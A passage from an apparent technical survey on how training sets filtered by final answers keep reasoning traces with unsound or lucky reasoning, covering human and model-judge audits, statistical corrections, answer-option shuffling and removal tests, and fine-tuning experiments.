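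Wang and colleagues also found more unsound traces on harder benchmarks. They drew up to 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to help choose one. Accuracy rose with more samples, but the accuracy reported by an automatic checker remained higher than the accuracy after people had rejected unsound solutions. The gap was much larger when they counted a problem as solved if any sample was right. A training set that keeps every right answer is not filtered by a reward model, so it may contain more unsound traces than the chosen solutions did.

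Unsound solutions were also longer. On a sample from MATH, they averaged 876 in length, compared with 537 for all solutions with right answers. On AIME, an American high-school competition, the averages were 1,169 and 973. This agrees with the poor results for long traces in Schumann and Riezler's selection experiment, but length does not explain the effect of difficulty. The unsound solutions to an olympiad-level benchmark were shorter on average than those to AIME, yet the unsound share was considerably higher.

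### Model strength and answer format

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. The physics questions were among the hardest in any of these audits, but the models were among the strongest, and few of their right answers lacked a valid argument. Schumann and Riezler made a more direct comparison by testing two sizes of Llama 3 on the same datasets with the same judge. The larger model had a lower unsound share on all three datasets, and the biggest drop was on AQuA, from 53% to 19%.

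On AIME, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower unsound share than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is more than forty times as large. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the larger model's missing steps and logical errors.

They also compared the small Qwen model with one trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The second model had a higher share of unsound traces, 25.9% against 16.0%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Judging from the accuracies of 30.0% and 27.8% on only 90 problems, these percentages stand for 7 of 27 traces with correct answers and 4 of 25.

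For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model that writes long reasoning, annotators found errors in only 2 of 69 solutions with right answers to AIME problems. However, they assessed only the short solution that follows the long reasoning, and many of these solutions were hard to check because they left out important details. In both faulty solutions, the long reasoning was correct and the error appeared only in the write-up. The 3% figure does not cover errors in the long reasoning, which also matter to a developer who trains on the whole trace.

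The table compares the main results.

| Audit | Models and questions | Judge | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B, typed mathematics answers | People | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, AIME | People | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, AIME, final write-up only | People | 3% |
| *Mining or Synthesis?* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics, by attempts needed | People | 28–49% |
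| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models, typed physics answers | People and models | 16% with any false step, 1% without a valid argument |
| Schumann and Riezler | Llama 3 1B, multiple-choice mathematics | GPT-4.1 | 34–54% |
| Schumann and Riezler | Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice mathematics | GPT-4.1 | 10–37% |

The only audit here designed around multiple choice also found the highest shares of right answers with unsound reasoning. Weak models cannot be the full explanation, because the more accurate of the two models below had the larger share. Minerva was right on 28% of MATH questions with typed answers, and 8% of its right answers had unsound reasoning. Llama 3 8B was right on 72% of a four-option version, or about 62% after the usual correction for guessing, yet 37% of its right answers had unsound reasoning.

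Answer options probably explain part of this, but the two audits also differ in other ways. The Minerva audit used temperature zero, while the Llama models sampled at temperature 1, which makes stray errors more likely. The Llama audit also used a very strict judge. None of these audits tested the same model on the same questions with and without options, so they cannot isolate the effect of format. Training experiments that change the distractors, described later, come closer to isolating it.

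### How reliable are model judges?

Expert reading is slow, so a developer with hundreds of thousands of traces will probably use a language model to judge them. The mathematics audit in *Mining or Synthesis?* suggests that such a judge can miss most unsound traces. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected about a quarter as many traces as the mathematicians did, and the other judge rejected about half as many. If the mathematicians' verdicts were correct, the two judges could have caught at most about 27% and 53% of the unsound traces in any group, even if they never rejected a sound one.

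The prompt told the judges to reject unjustified jumps and lucky guesses, so lenient instructions don't explain why their estimates of how many traces are unsound are much too low. Both judges did find more unsound traces in the groups that needed more attempts, and they could therefore still be useful for comparing batches of traces.

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight model judges on the physics traces, measuring each judge's sensitivity (the fraction of traces with errors that it flags) and specificity (the fraction of traces without errors that it passes). The best judge, Anthropic's Fable 5, had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96% across all the traces. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97% of the traces with errors, but its specificity was only 8% because it flagged nearly every trace.

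Those figures include traces with wrong answers, which an outcome filter would already have discarded. On the right-answer traces, the average of sensitivity and specificity across the eight judges was 0.586, where 0.5 is chance. The judges flagged about 52% of the 24 right-answer traces that contained an error. Most of those errors were minor, so this doesn't mean the judges missed half of the unsound traces. Still, a judge that does well on a mixture of right and wrong answers may do badly on the traces a developer keeps.

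Showing judges the answer key does not help them find errors in right-answer traces. When Yeadon and colleagues told judges the correct answer, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in wrong-answer traces, because a mismatch with the key shows that something has gone wrong. In right-answer traces with errors, the judges caught about 44% with the key and 52% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. A kept trace always agrees with the key, so the comparison never gives the judge a reason to look harder.

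Agreement with the key can hide an error that the judge would otherwise find. Yeadon and colleagues also took traces with wrong answers and told seven judges that those answers were correct. The share of traces the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the real answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. In 55% of the cases where a judge had previously identified the exact step with the first error, it now passed the trace. The same thing happens when a benchmark's key is wrong and a model makes the same mistake. The filter keeps the trace because its answer matches the key, and the judge then accepts it for the same reason.

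GPT-4.1, the judge in Schumann and Riezler's study, was also given the correct answer, but it did much better in their tests. On the human-labeled GSM8K traces described earlier, it rejected all 91 unsound traces and passed 103 of the 109 sound ones. They do not report how many of the 91 had right answers. If many had wrong answers, having the correct answer would have made those traces easier to catch. The perfect score on unsound traces would then overstate how well GPT-4.1 does on kept traces, which all have right answers.

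Some of the six disagreements were about wording. One trace called the sum of two prices their "average" and then halved it correctly in the next step. GPT-4.1's objection to another trace was stronger. In that problem, a runner who takes 40 seconds becomes 10% faster. The trace subtracts 10% from the time to get 36 seconds, which matches the answer key. But running 10% faster takes about 36.4 seconds, so the key is wrong and the human reader missed the mistake.

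Schumann and Riezler also replaced one number in each of 200 AQuA reference solutions with a random one. GPT-4.1 rejected 154 of the 159 altered solutions whose originals it had accepted. A random number is probably easier to notice than a mistake a model would naturally make. More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 rejected the other 41 solutions in their original form, and a manual check found an error in every one. By this standard, about a fifth of the dataset's own reference solutions are unsound. That rate is a useful baseline when the same judge rejects half of a small model's traces.

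### Correcting an audit for the judge's errors

If a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the share of traces it flags. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judge flags some unsound traces correctly and some sound traces by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × unsound share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − unsound share)

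Solving for the unsound share gives

unsound share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

GPT-4.1 flagged 53% of the right-answer traces that Llama 3 1B wrote for AQuA. In the GSM8K test, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 103/109, or 94.5%. Correcting for these error rates gives an unsound share of (0.53 − 0.055)/0.945, or about 50%. The correction is small because the judge made few errors in that test. If its sensitivity on the AQuA traces were 80%, the same calculation would give 64%.

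The judge's sensitivity and specificity should be measured on right-answer traces like those in the audit. A developer could have experts label a random sample of kept traces, compare the labels with the judge's verdicts, and apply the resulting estimates to the rest. The sample has to include enough unsound traces, because an estimate of sensitivity based on only 24, as in the physics study, has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

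The correction is almost useless with a poor judge because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which Zhang and Martinez call the acceptance gap. On the right-answer physics traces, the average gap was about 0.17, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of about six points in the corrected estimate. When the gap is zero, the judge flags sound and unsound traces equally often, and no correction is possible. The method also corrects only the total, so it doesn't help decide which flagged traces to remove.

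### Why asking the same judge again adds little

Running a judge several times on the same trace and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy if the judge's errors are independent. If a judge makes a random mistake 20% of the time, the majority of ten verdicts will usually be correct. But if it consistently gets a particular step wrong, most of the verdicts will probably contain the same error, and voting is unlikely to correct it.

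Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if repeated judgments of the same item are independent, given whether the item is really correct, and 1 if they are always identical. N judgments then contain as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.7, ten judgments are worth 1.4 independent ones, and even a million would be worth no more than 1/0.7, or 1.43.

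Zhang and Martinez measured correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the balanced half of their answer-checking benchmark. In their standard prompt condition, doubling the number of judgments from ten to twenty would have raised the effective number of independent judgments from 1.81 to 1.89 for the least correlated model and left it at 1.12 for the most correlated. The judges' ratings of each item's difficulty also helped little, explaining less than 15% of the extra variation between items for four of the six models with usable ratings. Judging the soundness of a long argument is a different task, and its correlations could be higher or lower, but we should expect some correlation for the same reason.

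A developer with a fixed budget would usually do better to judge more traces once each than to judge the same traces repeatedly. A different model might make different mistakes, though both judges in the mathematics audit erred in the same direction. Expert labels for a small random sample are safer because they can reveal the judge's consistent errors.

### Comparing the guessing formula with judged traces

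The knowledge-or-guess formula estimates the lucky share from accuracy alone, and an audit estimates the unsound share by reading the traces. Schumann and Riezler report the figures needed for both estimates but do not compare them. The lucky shares in this table are newly calculated from the accuracies they report. The table also applies the judge correction to all three datasets, using GPT-4.1's results on GSM8K.

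| Model and dataset | Options | Right answers | Lucky share from formula | Judged unsound | Corrected for judge error | Guess rate that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AQuA | 5 | 41.9% | 35% | 53% | 50% | 27% |
| 1B, MATH | 4 | 45.1% | 41% | 54% | 52% | 30% |
| 1B, GSM8K | 6 | 55.6% | 16% | 34% | 30% | 27% |
| 8B, AQuA | 5 | 77.2% | 7% | 19% | 14% | 32% |
| 8B, MATH | 4 | 71.7% | 13% | 37% | 33% | 46% |
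| 8B, GSM8K | 6 | 92.4% | 2% | 10% | 5% | 36% |

The formula ranks the six cases in nearly the same order as the judge does, with one pair of neighbors swapped, but its estimate is lower in every case. For the smaller model, the gap is between 11 and 15 percentage points after the correction. For the larger model on MATH, the corrected unsound share is about two and a half times the formula's estimate.

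The two columns cover different sets of traces. The accuracies come from the smaller model on about 2,000 questions per dataset, including questions it could not answer. The judged shares cover one random trace for each of the 200 questions in the selection experiment, all of which had at least six right answers out of 32. Leaving out the hardest questions should lower the unsound share, while taking one trace per question should raise it, as it does in a training set.

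The second effect can be large. Suppose the audited questions have five options and fall into four equal groups, with 8, 16, 24 and 32 right answers out of 32 per question. The formula gives a lucky share of 15% if all right answers count equally, but 27% if only one per question counts. Depending on how right answers are actually distributed across the audited questions, the formula's estimate for them could be higher or lower than the figure in the table, so a gap of a few points means little.

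A more basic reason for the gap is that the judge rejected any trace that was not fully correct, whether or not the answer was lucky. That included traces where the model could solve the problem but made a harmless slip. This probably matters most for the larger model, which gives few wrong answers and so has little room for blind guessing. The difference between the two columns also isn't the share of traces that are unsound but not lucky, because some lucky traces have sound reasoning.

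The formula may also underestimate luck because it assumes blind guessing. The last column of the table shows how often the model's guesses would have to be right for the lucky share to equal the corrected unsound share. For the smaller model, this is between 27% and 30%, compared with 17% to 25% for blind guesses. A model could reach that with little skill at ruling out options. The larger model would have to narrow four options to about two on MATH, and six to about three on GSM8K. That is possible for a model that can estimate the size of an answer, but it is a stronger assumption.

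By contrast, missing or unreadable answer letters raise the formula's estimate, as the slips discussed earlier do, so correcting for them would widen the gap.

Harmless slips and informed guesses could each explain most of the gap, and a judge's verdict of "not fully correct" could apply to either. Replacing the easy distractors with harder ones could help tell them apart, because a model that relies on elimination should then do worse, while a small slip in an otherwise valid calculation should matter no more than before.

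## Experiments that shuffle or remove the answer options

Besides auditing what a model wrote, a developer can change the answer options and see whether its answer changes. Shuffling the options shows whether the model was choosing a letter rather than an answer, and removing them shows whether it can answer without them. These tests require no expert readers, but each extra attempt requires generating another trace.

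### Asking again in a different order

Option permutation means asking the same question with its options in a new order. If the correct answer moves from B to D, a model that can solve the question should also switch from B to D. To use this as a filter, a developer asks each question in r random orders and keeps the traces for that question only if the model chooses the correct answer every time.

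Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest. The known questions always pass. A guessed question passes in one order with probability 1/m and in all r orders with probability m^(−r), so

remaining lucky share = (1 − k)m^(−r) / (k + (1 − k)m^(−r))

With k = 0.2 and four options, the lucky share is 50% with one order, 20% with two and 6% with three.

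In this formula k is a share of questions, whereas in the original knowledge-or-guess model it was a share of attempts. If a model works out a question in 20% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it will be right in all three orders 6.4% of the time, and each of those three right answers still has a 50% chance of being lucky. The filter removes questions that the model never solves, but it can't separate the lucky traces from the others when the model solves a question only occasionally.

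It also discards good traces. A model that is right 80% of the time on the questions it can solve will be right in all three orders on only 51% of them. In the example, the lucky share after three orders would then be 11% instead of 6%.

Shuffling contributes to these reductions when the model habitually guesses the same letter. A model that always answers A when it is stuck will be right on about a quarter of those questions, and asking again in the same order will produce A again. A new random order moves the correct answer to a different letter three times out of four, and the repeated A is then wrong. If the guesses are independent, asking three times in the same order works just as well, because a blind guesser has a one in four chance each time with or without shuffling.

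Informed guesses are harder to catch because they depend on what the options say. A model that chose 80 euros for the coat because that number appeared in the question would choose it wherever it was listed. The table gives the remaining lucky share for several kinds of guessing, again with k = 0.2 and four options, and correct answers spread evenly across the option letters.

| What the model does when it can't solve a question | One attempt | Two | Three |
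|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly, same order or shuffled | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Always picks the same letter, same order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the same letter, shuffled | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Rules out two distractors and guesses between the other two options, same order or shuffled | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Follows a surface cue that is right on a quarter of questions, same order or shuffled | 50% | 50% | 50% |

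A model that samples its words at random will change some answers even when the options aren't shuffled. To measure the effect of order, a developer therefore also needs to repeat each question with the options in the same order. Subtracting the rate of changed answers in these repeats from the rate under shuffling gives the effect of order.

### Which orders to use

Four options have 24 possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Testing only the cyclic orders, or rotations, takes fewer attempts. Each rotation moves every option along one place, with the last moving to the front. With m options, this takes m attempts and puts each option in each position once. The smallest test uses only the original order and its reverse.

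Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) compared these choices in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*. They tested ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters on 17 tasks, using every possible order of the answer options, and recorded the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once. They then checked how well smaller sets of orders predicted that share across models and tasks.

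| Orders tested | Attempts, four options | Attempts, ten options | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 3,628,800 | Reference |
| Cyclic | 4 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Random, as many as there are options | 4 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Original and reversed | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Two random orders | 2 | 2 | 0.48 |

For four options, rotations gave nearly the same results as the full set of orders, with a sixth as many orders to test. These figures describe how often a model changes its answers across a whole task, so they don't show that rotations would catch the same individual questions. A question will still pass if the model's answer changes only in an order that wasn't tested.

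Rotating the options is more reliable than shuffling them at random for catching a model that always picks the same letter. Two random orders can put the correct option under the same letter, but two different rotations never do, so a model that always answers A cannot be right in both. Reversing the order also always moves the correct option when there are four options. With five, the middle option stays at C, so a model that always answers C passes whenever C is correct.

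Goliakova and colleagues also propose worst accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every tested order, which is also the share that would pass the permutation filter. Over rotations, it explained 92% of the variation in the full rate of change and 96% of the variation in ordinary accuracy, so it is a reasonable single number to report.

DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data includes about 22,000 multiple-choice questions. If every question had four options, one trace per rotation would require about 88,000 traces, and one per possible order would require about 528,000. A developer who already samples 16 traces per question can sample four in each rotation without generating any more traces, and the four repeats within each rotation provide the same-order comparison.

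### Does shuffling lower accuracy?

Two studies that shuffled the options of medical questions got very different results. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from each of three datasets, shuffled each question's options once, and asked GPT-4o-mini again. This was a side check in an audit that mainly edits questions and reasoning. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B with the options in their original and shuffled orders, averaging three runs. The studies share two datasets.

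| Model | Dataset | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MedQA | 76.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MedMCQA | 69.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical part of MMLU | 86.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | MedQA | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | MedMCQA | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedQA | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 56.1% | 56.5% |

Across Yang and colleagues' six datasets, average accuracy changed by 0.3 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, though accuracy on some individual datasets changed by two or three points. GPT-4o-mini's losses were between 27 and 45 points, far more than sampling error in 200 questions could produce.

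A preference for certain letters is unlikely to explain the 45-point fall in accuracy. If a benchmark's correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the original order favors a model with such a preference no more than a random order would. Shuffling will then change many answers, but about as many will become right as become wrong. Something about the original order must have helped the model for accuracy to fall this much. The correct answers could have been mostly in the positions it prefers, but the other two models' scores on the same datasets give no sign of that.

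Memorization could also have raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in the original order, if the model had seen the questions in training and memorized only the answer letters. A memorized letter is always right in the original order and right a quarter of the time after a shuffle, so shuffling reduces the expected number of right answers by 0.75 for each such question. To account for the observed losses, the model would need to have memorized only the letter for 36% of the MedMCQA questions and about 60% of the questions in the other two sets. That seems like a lot for a model that can usually identify a correct medical answer by its content.

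A scoring mistake is another possible explanation. If a script compares the new letters with the old key, even a perfect model scores about 25%. Two of the three shuffled scores are well above that, so a complete mismatch doesn't fit the results, although a partial one might. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as real sensitivity to position. They report that GPT-4o-mini chose the same content in both orders on only 28.5% to 46.5% of questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

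Cavalin and colleagues tested the larger GPT-4o on MedQA, using ten five-option versions of each question, half of them shuffled. If shuffling had lowered accuracy by 40 points, the average over the ten versions would have fallen by about 20. It was 86%, compared with 85% for the original questions alone. This isn't conclusive because the model is different, but the small changes look much more typical. Repeating the GPT-4o-mini test and saving the text of every chosen option would probably explain the large change in that test.

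### Stable accuracy can hide changing answers

Accuracy can change by less than one point even when many of the model's answers change. If 10% of its answers go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. The useful number for finding lucky traces is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the content of the chosen option changes.

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) measured how often shuffling the options changed the answers of ten models that choose in one step, without writing any reasoning. One shuffle per question changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on average over five benchmarks, and 27.7% on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. The model gave identical answers when given the same request twice, so these changes came from the order. The other models' averages ranged from 5% to 31%.

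There were more changes when there were more options. The table shows averages for two open models on two text-classification tasks. Its last column shows the results when the researchers averaged the models' log-probabilities over every rotation of the options, a common remedy for sensitivity to order.

| Number of options | Answers changed by a shuffle | After averaging over rotations |
|---|---|---|
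| 2 | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 8.0% |

Averaging over rotations of the answer options reduces the changes caused by shuffling but doesn't eliminate them, because the set of rotations depends on the starting order. The 24 possible orders of four options form six separate sets of four rotations, and a shuffle can move a question from one set to another.

Huang and colleagues also scored each option on its own with a yes/no question, to measure the model's certainty independently of option order. With 20 options, Qwen3-8B changed more than a third of its answers when its top option had a probability below 0.8 by this measure, and 7% when the probability was at least 0.999. A changed answer is therefore reasonable evidence that the model's certainty was low. The probability of the chosen letter was much less informative, averaging at least 93% even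 on questions where changes were common.

A preference for certain letters doesn't explain every changed answer. When the researchers rearranged only the less likely options and left the top three in place, 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers still changed. Rearranging only the top three changed 14.0%. So a shuffle can change which of two likely options the model picks, even if both keep their letters.

Their remedy, Runoff, first scores the options separately and keeps at least three of the most likely ones. It then compares these in every rotation of the model's own ranking. Neither step uses the original order, and shuffling changed none of the two open models' answers. Average accuracy was between one and two points lower than when averaging over all rotations. Runoff was three to four times faster than that method with 20 options, but slightly slower with three to six.

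A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. With Runoff, Qwen3-8B never changed an answer on MMLU-Pro when the options changed position, yet 48% of its answers were wrong. A developer who uses changed answers to find guesses should test the model without a remedy like Runoff, because it would make the guesses consistent too.

All of these flip rates come from models that answered without written reasoning. Goliakova and colleagues, who also scored models this way, cite earlier evidence that it can produce more flips than letting a model write out its answer. Flip rates for long reasoning traces could therefore be lower.

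### Scoring only the consistent answers

Cavalin and colleagues built a benchmark that scores models on consistency. They made 26 versions of each five-option MedQA question, including the original. Some versions shuffle the options, some replace a distractor with "none of the above", and others pair the correct answer with a single distractor. The table shows how often four models answered the original correctly and how often they answered all 26 versions correctly.

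| Model | Right on the original | Right on all 26 versions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% | 0.28 |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 look equally good by ordinary accuracy on the original questions, but one is consistently right much more often than the other.

With 26 versions of each question, a slip rate of only 0.5% per version would make a model fail at least once on 12% of the questions it knows. The drop from 85% to 73% therefore doesn't mean that 12% of GPT-4o's answers were guesses. The instructions also asked for the letter before the explanation, so the models couldn't work out the answer in writing first.

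The adjusted score is the original accuracy multiplied by a consistency index, which is one minus the gap between the first two columns. For MedLlama3, the gap is 0.56, so the index is 0.44 and the score is 0.74 × 0.44, or about 0.32. This formula penalizes weak models only lightly because the gap can't be larger than the original accuracy. A blind guesser on four-option questions would get 25% of the originals right but almost no question right in all versions, so its index would be 0.75 and its score 0.19. The share of questions answered correctly in all versions is the better measure for a filter because it would be close to zero for this guesser, as it should be.

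### Taking the options away

Shuffling the options leaves the correct answer among them, so a model can still pick it with an informed guess. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options, using questions whose answers a program could check. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models.

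Blind guessing would produce some of that difference. Under the knowledge-or-guess equation, a model that answers a fraction f of the questions correctly without options should score f + (1 − f)/m when given m options. Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above this level exploitation, and they found it in nearly every model.

This could change an estimate of luck. Suppose a model scores 92% on four-option questions. The usual formula implies that it works out 89% of the answers and that 3% of its right answers are lucky. If it scores only 60% without options, blind guessing on the other 40% of questions would raise its score to 70%, leaving 22 points of its multiple-choice score unexplained. About 35% of its right multiple-choice answers would then depend on seeing the options.

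Not all of that 35% is luck, because substituting each option into an equation can prove which one is correct. Strict grading may also make the score without options too low. The study's grading program compared numbers after rounding and checked formulas for equivalence, but it could still reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Other cases are closer to luck. A model might calculate 81, see that it isn't an option, and choose 80 because it is the closest. If 80 is correct, the filter would keep the trace even though its calculation is wrong. Among questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them, they chose the option closest to their earlier wrong answer about 23% of the time. The figure was 59% to 86% for the three Gemma 3 models, which don't write long reasoning.

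When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. A developer could generate traces this way by having the model write its solution before showing it the options and asking for a single letter, so that the solution could not rely on elimination. This procedure is difficult with many reasoning models because they start reasoning again when the options appear, but users can switch reasoning off for the second step with the Qwen3 models.

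Raman and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with "no other option is correct" on a quarter of four-option questions. A model that had worked out the answer should notice that it was missing. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model chose the replacement in only 58% of these cases and a wrong option in the rest. When the correct answer was present, it rarely chose "no other option is correct". The test is therefore a promising way to find questions on which a model relies on the answer options, though it can also choose a wrong option because it miscalculated.

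According to the summary of the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made. Wrong answers that cluster on one distractor can still show that the model isn't guessing blindly, but they are weaker evidence of a particular misconception.

Many questions don't make sense without their options. For example, "Which of the following is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers. After removing questions that refer to their options, Raman and colleagues had 7,130 (59%) of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions left, and a program could not grade all of those. Removing the options therefore works best for questions that ask for calculations or short factual answers. Training on questions rewritten without options is a separate remedy, discussed later.

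### Showing only the options

In the reverse experiment, the model sees the options but not the question. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the options or from memory. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, all 12 models beat chance on three benchmarks, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options. Written reasoning significantly improved these scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

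The researchers read 180 of the ARC traces to see how the models chose. In some, the model relied on a shallow cue, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. The reconstructions matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. None matched the original word for word, which makes simple recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

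These are informed guesses that would stay the same however the options were shuffled. They can also involve real knowledge, such as the biology needed to recognize the only true statement about animals in a list.

The effect depends heavily on how the distractors were written. Raman and colleagues found that, without seeing the questions, all but one of their reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge. On datasets that originally asked for typed answers and had distractors added later, models often scored near or below chance. Harder distractors helped only partly. MMLU-Pro has ten options and harder distractors than MMLU, but reasoning models still gained more from its options alone than other models gained from MMLU's.

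A choices-only score could replace 1/m as the guess rate in the lucky-share formula. For a model that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, raising the guess rate from 25% to 40% doubles the estimated lucky share from 14% to 29%. The correction is rough because the score covers all the questions, while the formula needs the guess rate on those the model can't solve. Its guesses on those may be less accurate than the score, or more accurate because the model is also given the question.

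### The guess test in Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes how the company chose questions for reinforcement learning. To exclude questions that are hard to solve but have easily guessed answers, it asked a model to guess each answer without writing any reasoning, and dropped the question if the model was right within eight tries.

This test works well for typed answers. If a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, at least one of eight guesses will be right only 0.8% of the time, so a success suggests that the answer is easy to guess or that the model has already learned it. With four options, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (3/4)^8, or 90%. The test would drop nine in ten such questions even if the model had learned nothing about them and the distractors were as plausible as the right answer. With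 ten options, it would drop 57%. The remaining questions would tend to be those whose distractors lead the model away from the right answer.

Moonshot AI avoided this problem by separately excluding multiple-choice questions, true/false questions and proofs. That removes the main source of blind luck, but it also discards every good question in those formats.

A developer who wants to keep multiple-choice questions could change the threshold instead. Dropping a four-option question only if at least five of eight quick guesses are right would remove about 3% of questions on which the model guesses blindly and 89% of those on which a surface cue leads it to the right answer three times out of four. It would also remove questions the model can answer correctly without writing anything. That may be acceptable when training on reasoning, since a right answer to such a question gives little evidence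 about the trace before it.

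## Training experiments: what lucky traces cost and which remedies help

Removing lucky traces is worth the effort only if they make the trained model worse. A direct test would train one copy of a model on lucky traces and another on sound traces for the same questions. Schumann and Riezler ran a less direct test, comparing questions that the model gets right more often with those it gets right less often.

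### Fine-tuning on questions grouped by success

They sampled 32 traces per question from Llama 2 7B on three datasets: AQuA, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and SocialIQA (questions about everyday social situations). They grouped the questions by how many of the 32 traces reached the right answer, drew 2,000 questions from each group and picked one trace with the right answer for each question. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each group's traces and measured how much its accuracy improved on held-out questions, using five random seeds.

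Accuracy improved least on questions the model had almost always answered wrong or almost always answered right. As the number of right answers increased, the gain rose steeply, peaked, and then fell in a roughly straight line. Schumann and Riezler describe this shape with a formula for "learning potential", which multiplies the fraction of wrong answers by solvability. For five options and 32 attempts, the formula gives 0.03 with two right answers, 0.65 with ten (the peak) and 0.25 with 24. With three options, guesses succeed more often, so the peak moves to 14 right answers.

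The gain on easy questions is small because the model could already answer them, not because of luck. The gain on the hardest questions may be small because most of their right answers were lucky, or because even a sound trace teaches a model little when the problem is much too hard for it. Training on a stronger model's sound traces for the same hard questions would help distinguish these explanations.

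### How much flawed reasoning a model tolerates

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, varied the quality of the traces directly. They had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 write solutions to MATH problems and kept those with right answers. They also had it write deliberately flawed solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on different mixtures of the two kinds of solution.

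| Deliberately flawed traces in the training set | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The small model scored 12% before training, so training only on flawed traces made it worse. Replacing a quarter of the good traces with flawed ones reduced its gain from 11 points to 6. The test has only 500 problems, and each figure is the best score reached during training, so differences of two or three points mean little.

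The same share of lucky traces would probably do less damage, since they end in the right answer and often contain some valid steps. The top row is also an imperfect baseline, because when Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's right-answer traces, they found four fundamentally flawed. One problem asks how many four-course programs a student can choose from six courses if the program must include English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The trace counts three programs with both algebra and geometry, then counts the same three twice more, once as "English, Algebra, and another math course" and once as English, geometry and another mathematics course. Its total of nine is right only because three programs include algebra without geometry and three include geometry without algebra.

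The same study also gives the best evidence that flawed traces can help. On GSM8K, the small model reached 29% after training on 594 human-written solutions, 38% after training on the same number of right-answer traces from the larger model, and 40% after training on wrong-answer traces. On MATH, the corresponding figures were 17%, 23% and 19%. Chandra and colleagues suggest that text from a similar model is easier to learn from than human writing. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions to MATH problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. The wrong-answer traces also contained plenty of usable work, and six of the ten that the researchers read had only minor problems.

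Right answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The small model scored 36% after training on right-answer traces and 16% after training on wrong-answer ones. Both sets came from the same larger model, so a difference between human and model writing can't explain the gap. These results suggest that a developer should worry more about a trace with no real working before a lucky answer than about a sound argument with one slip.

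### The weight of a lone right answer

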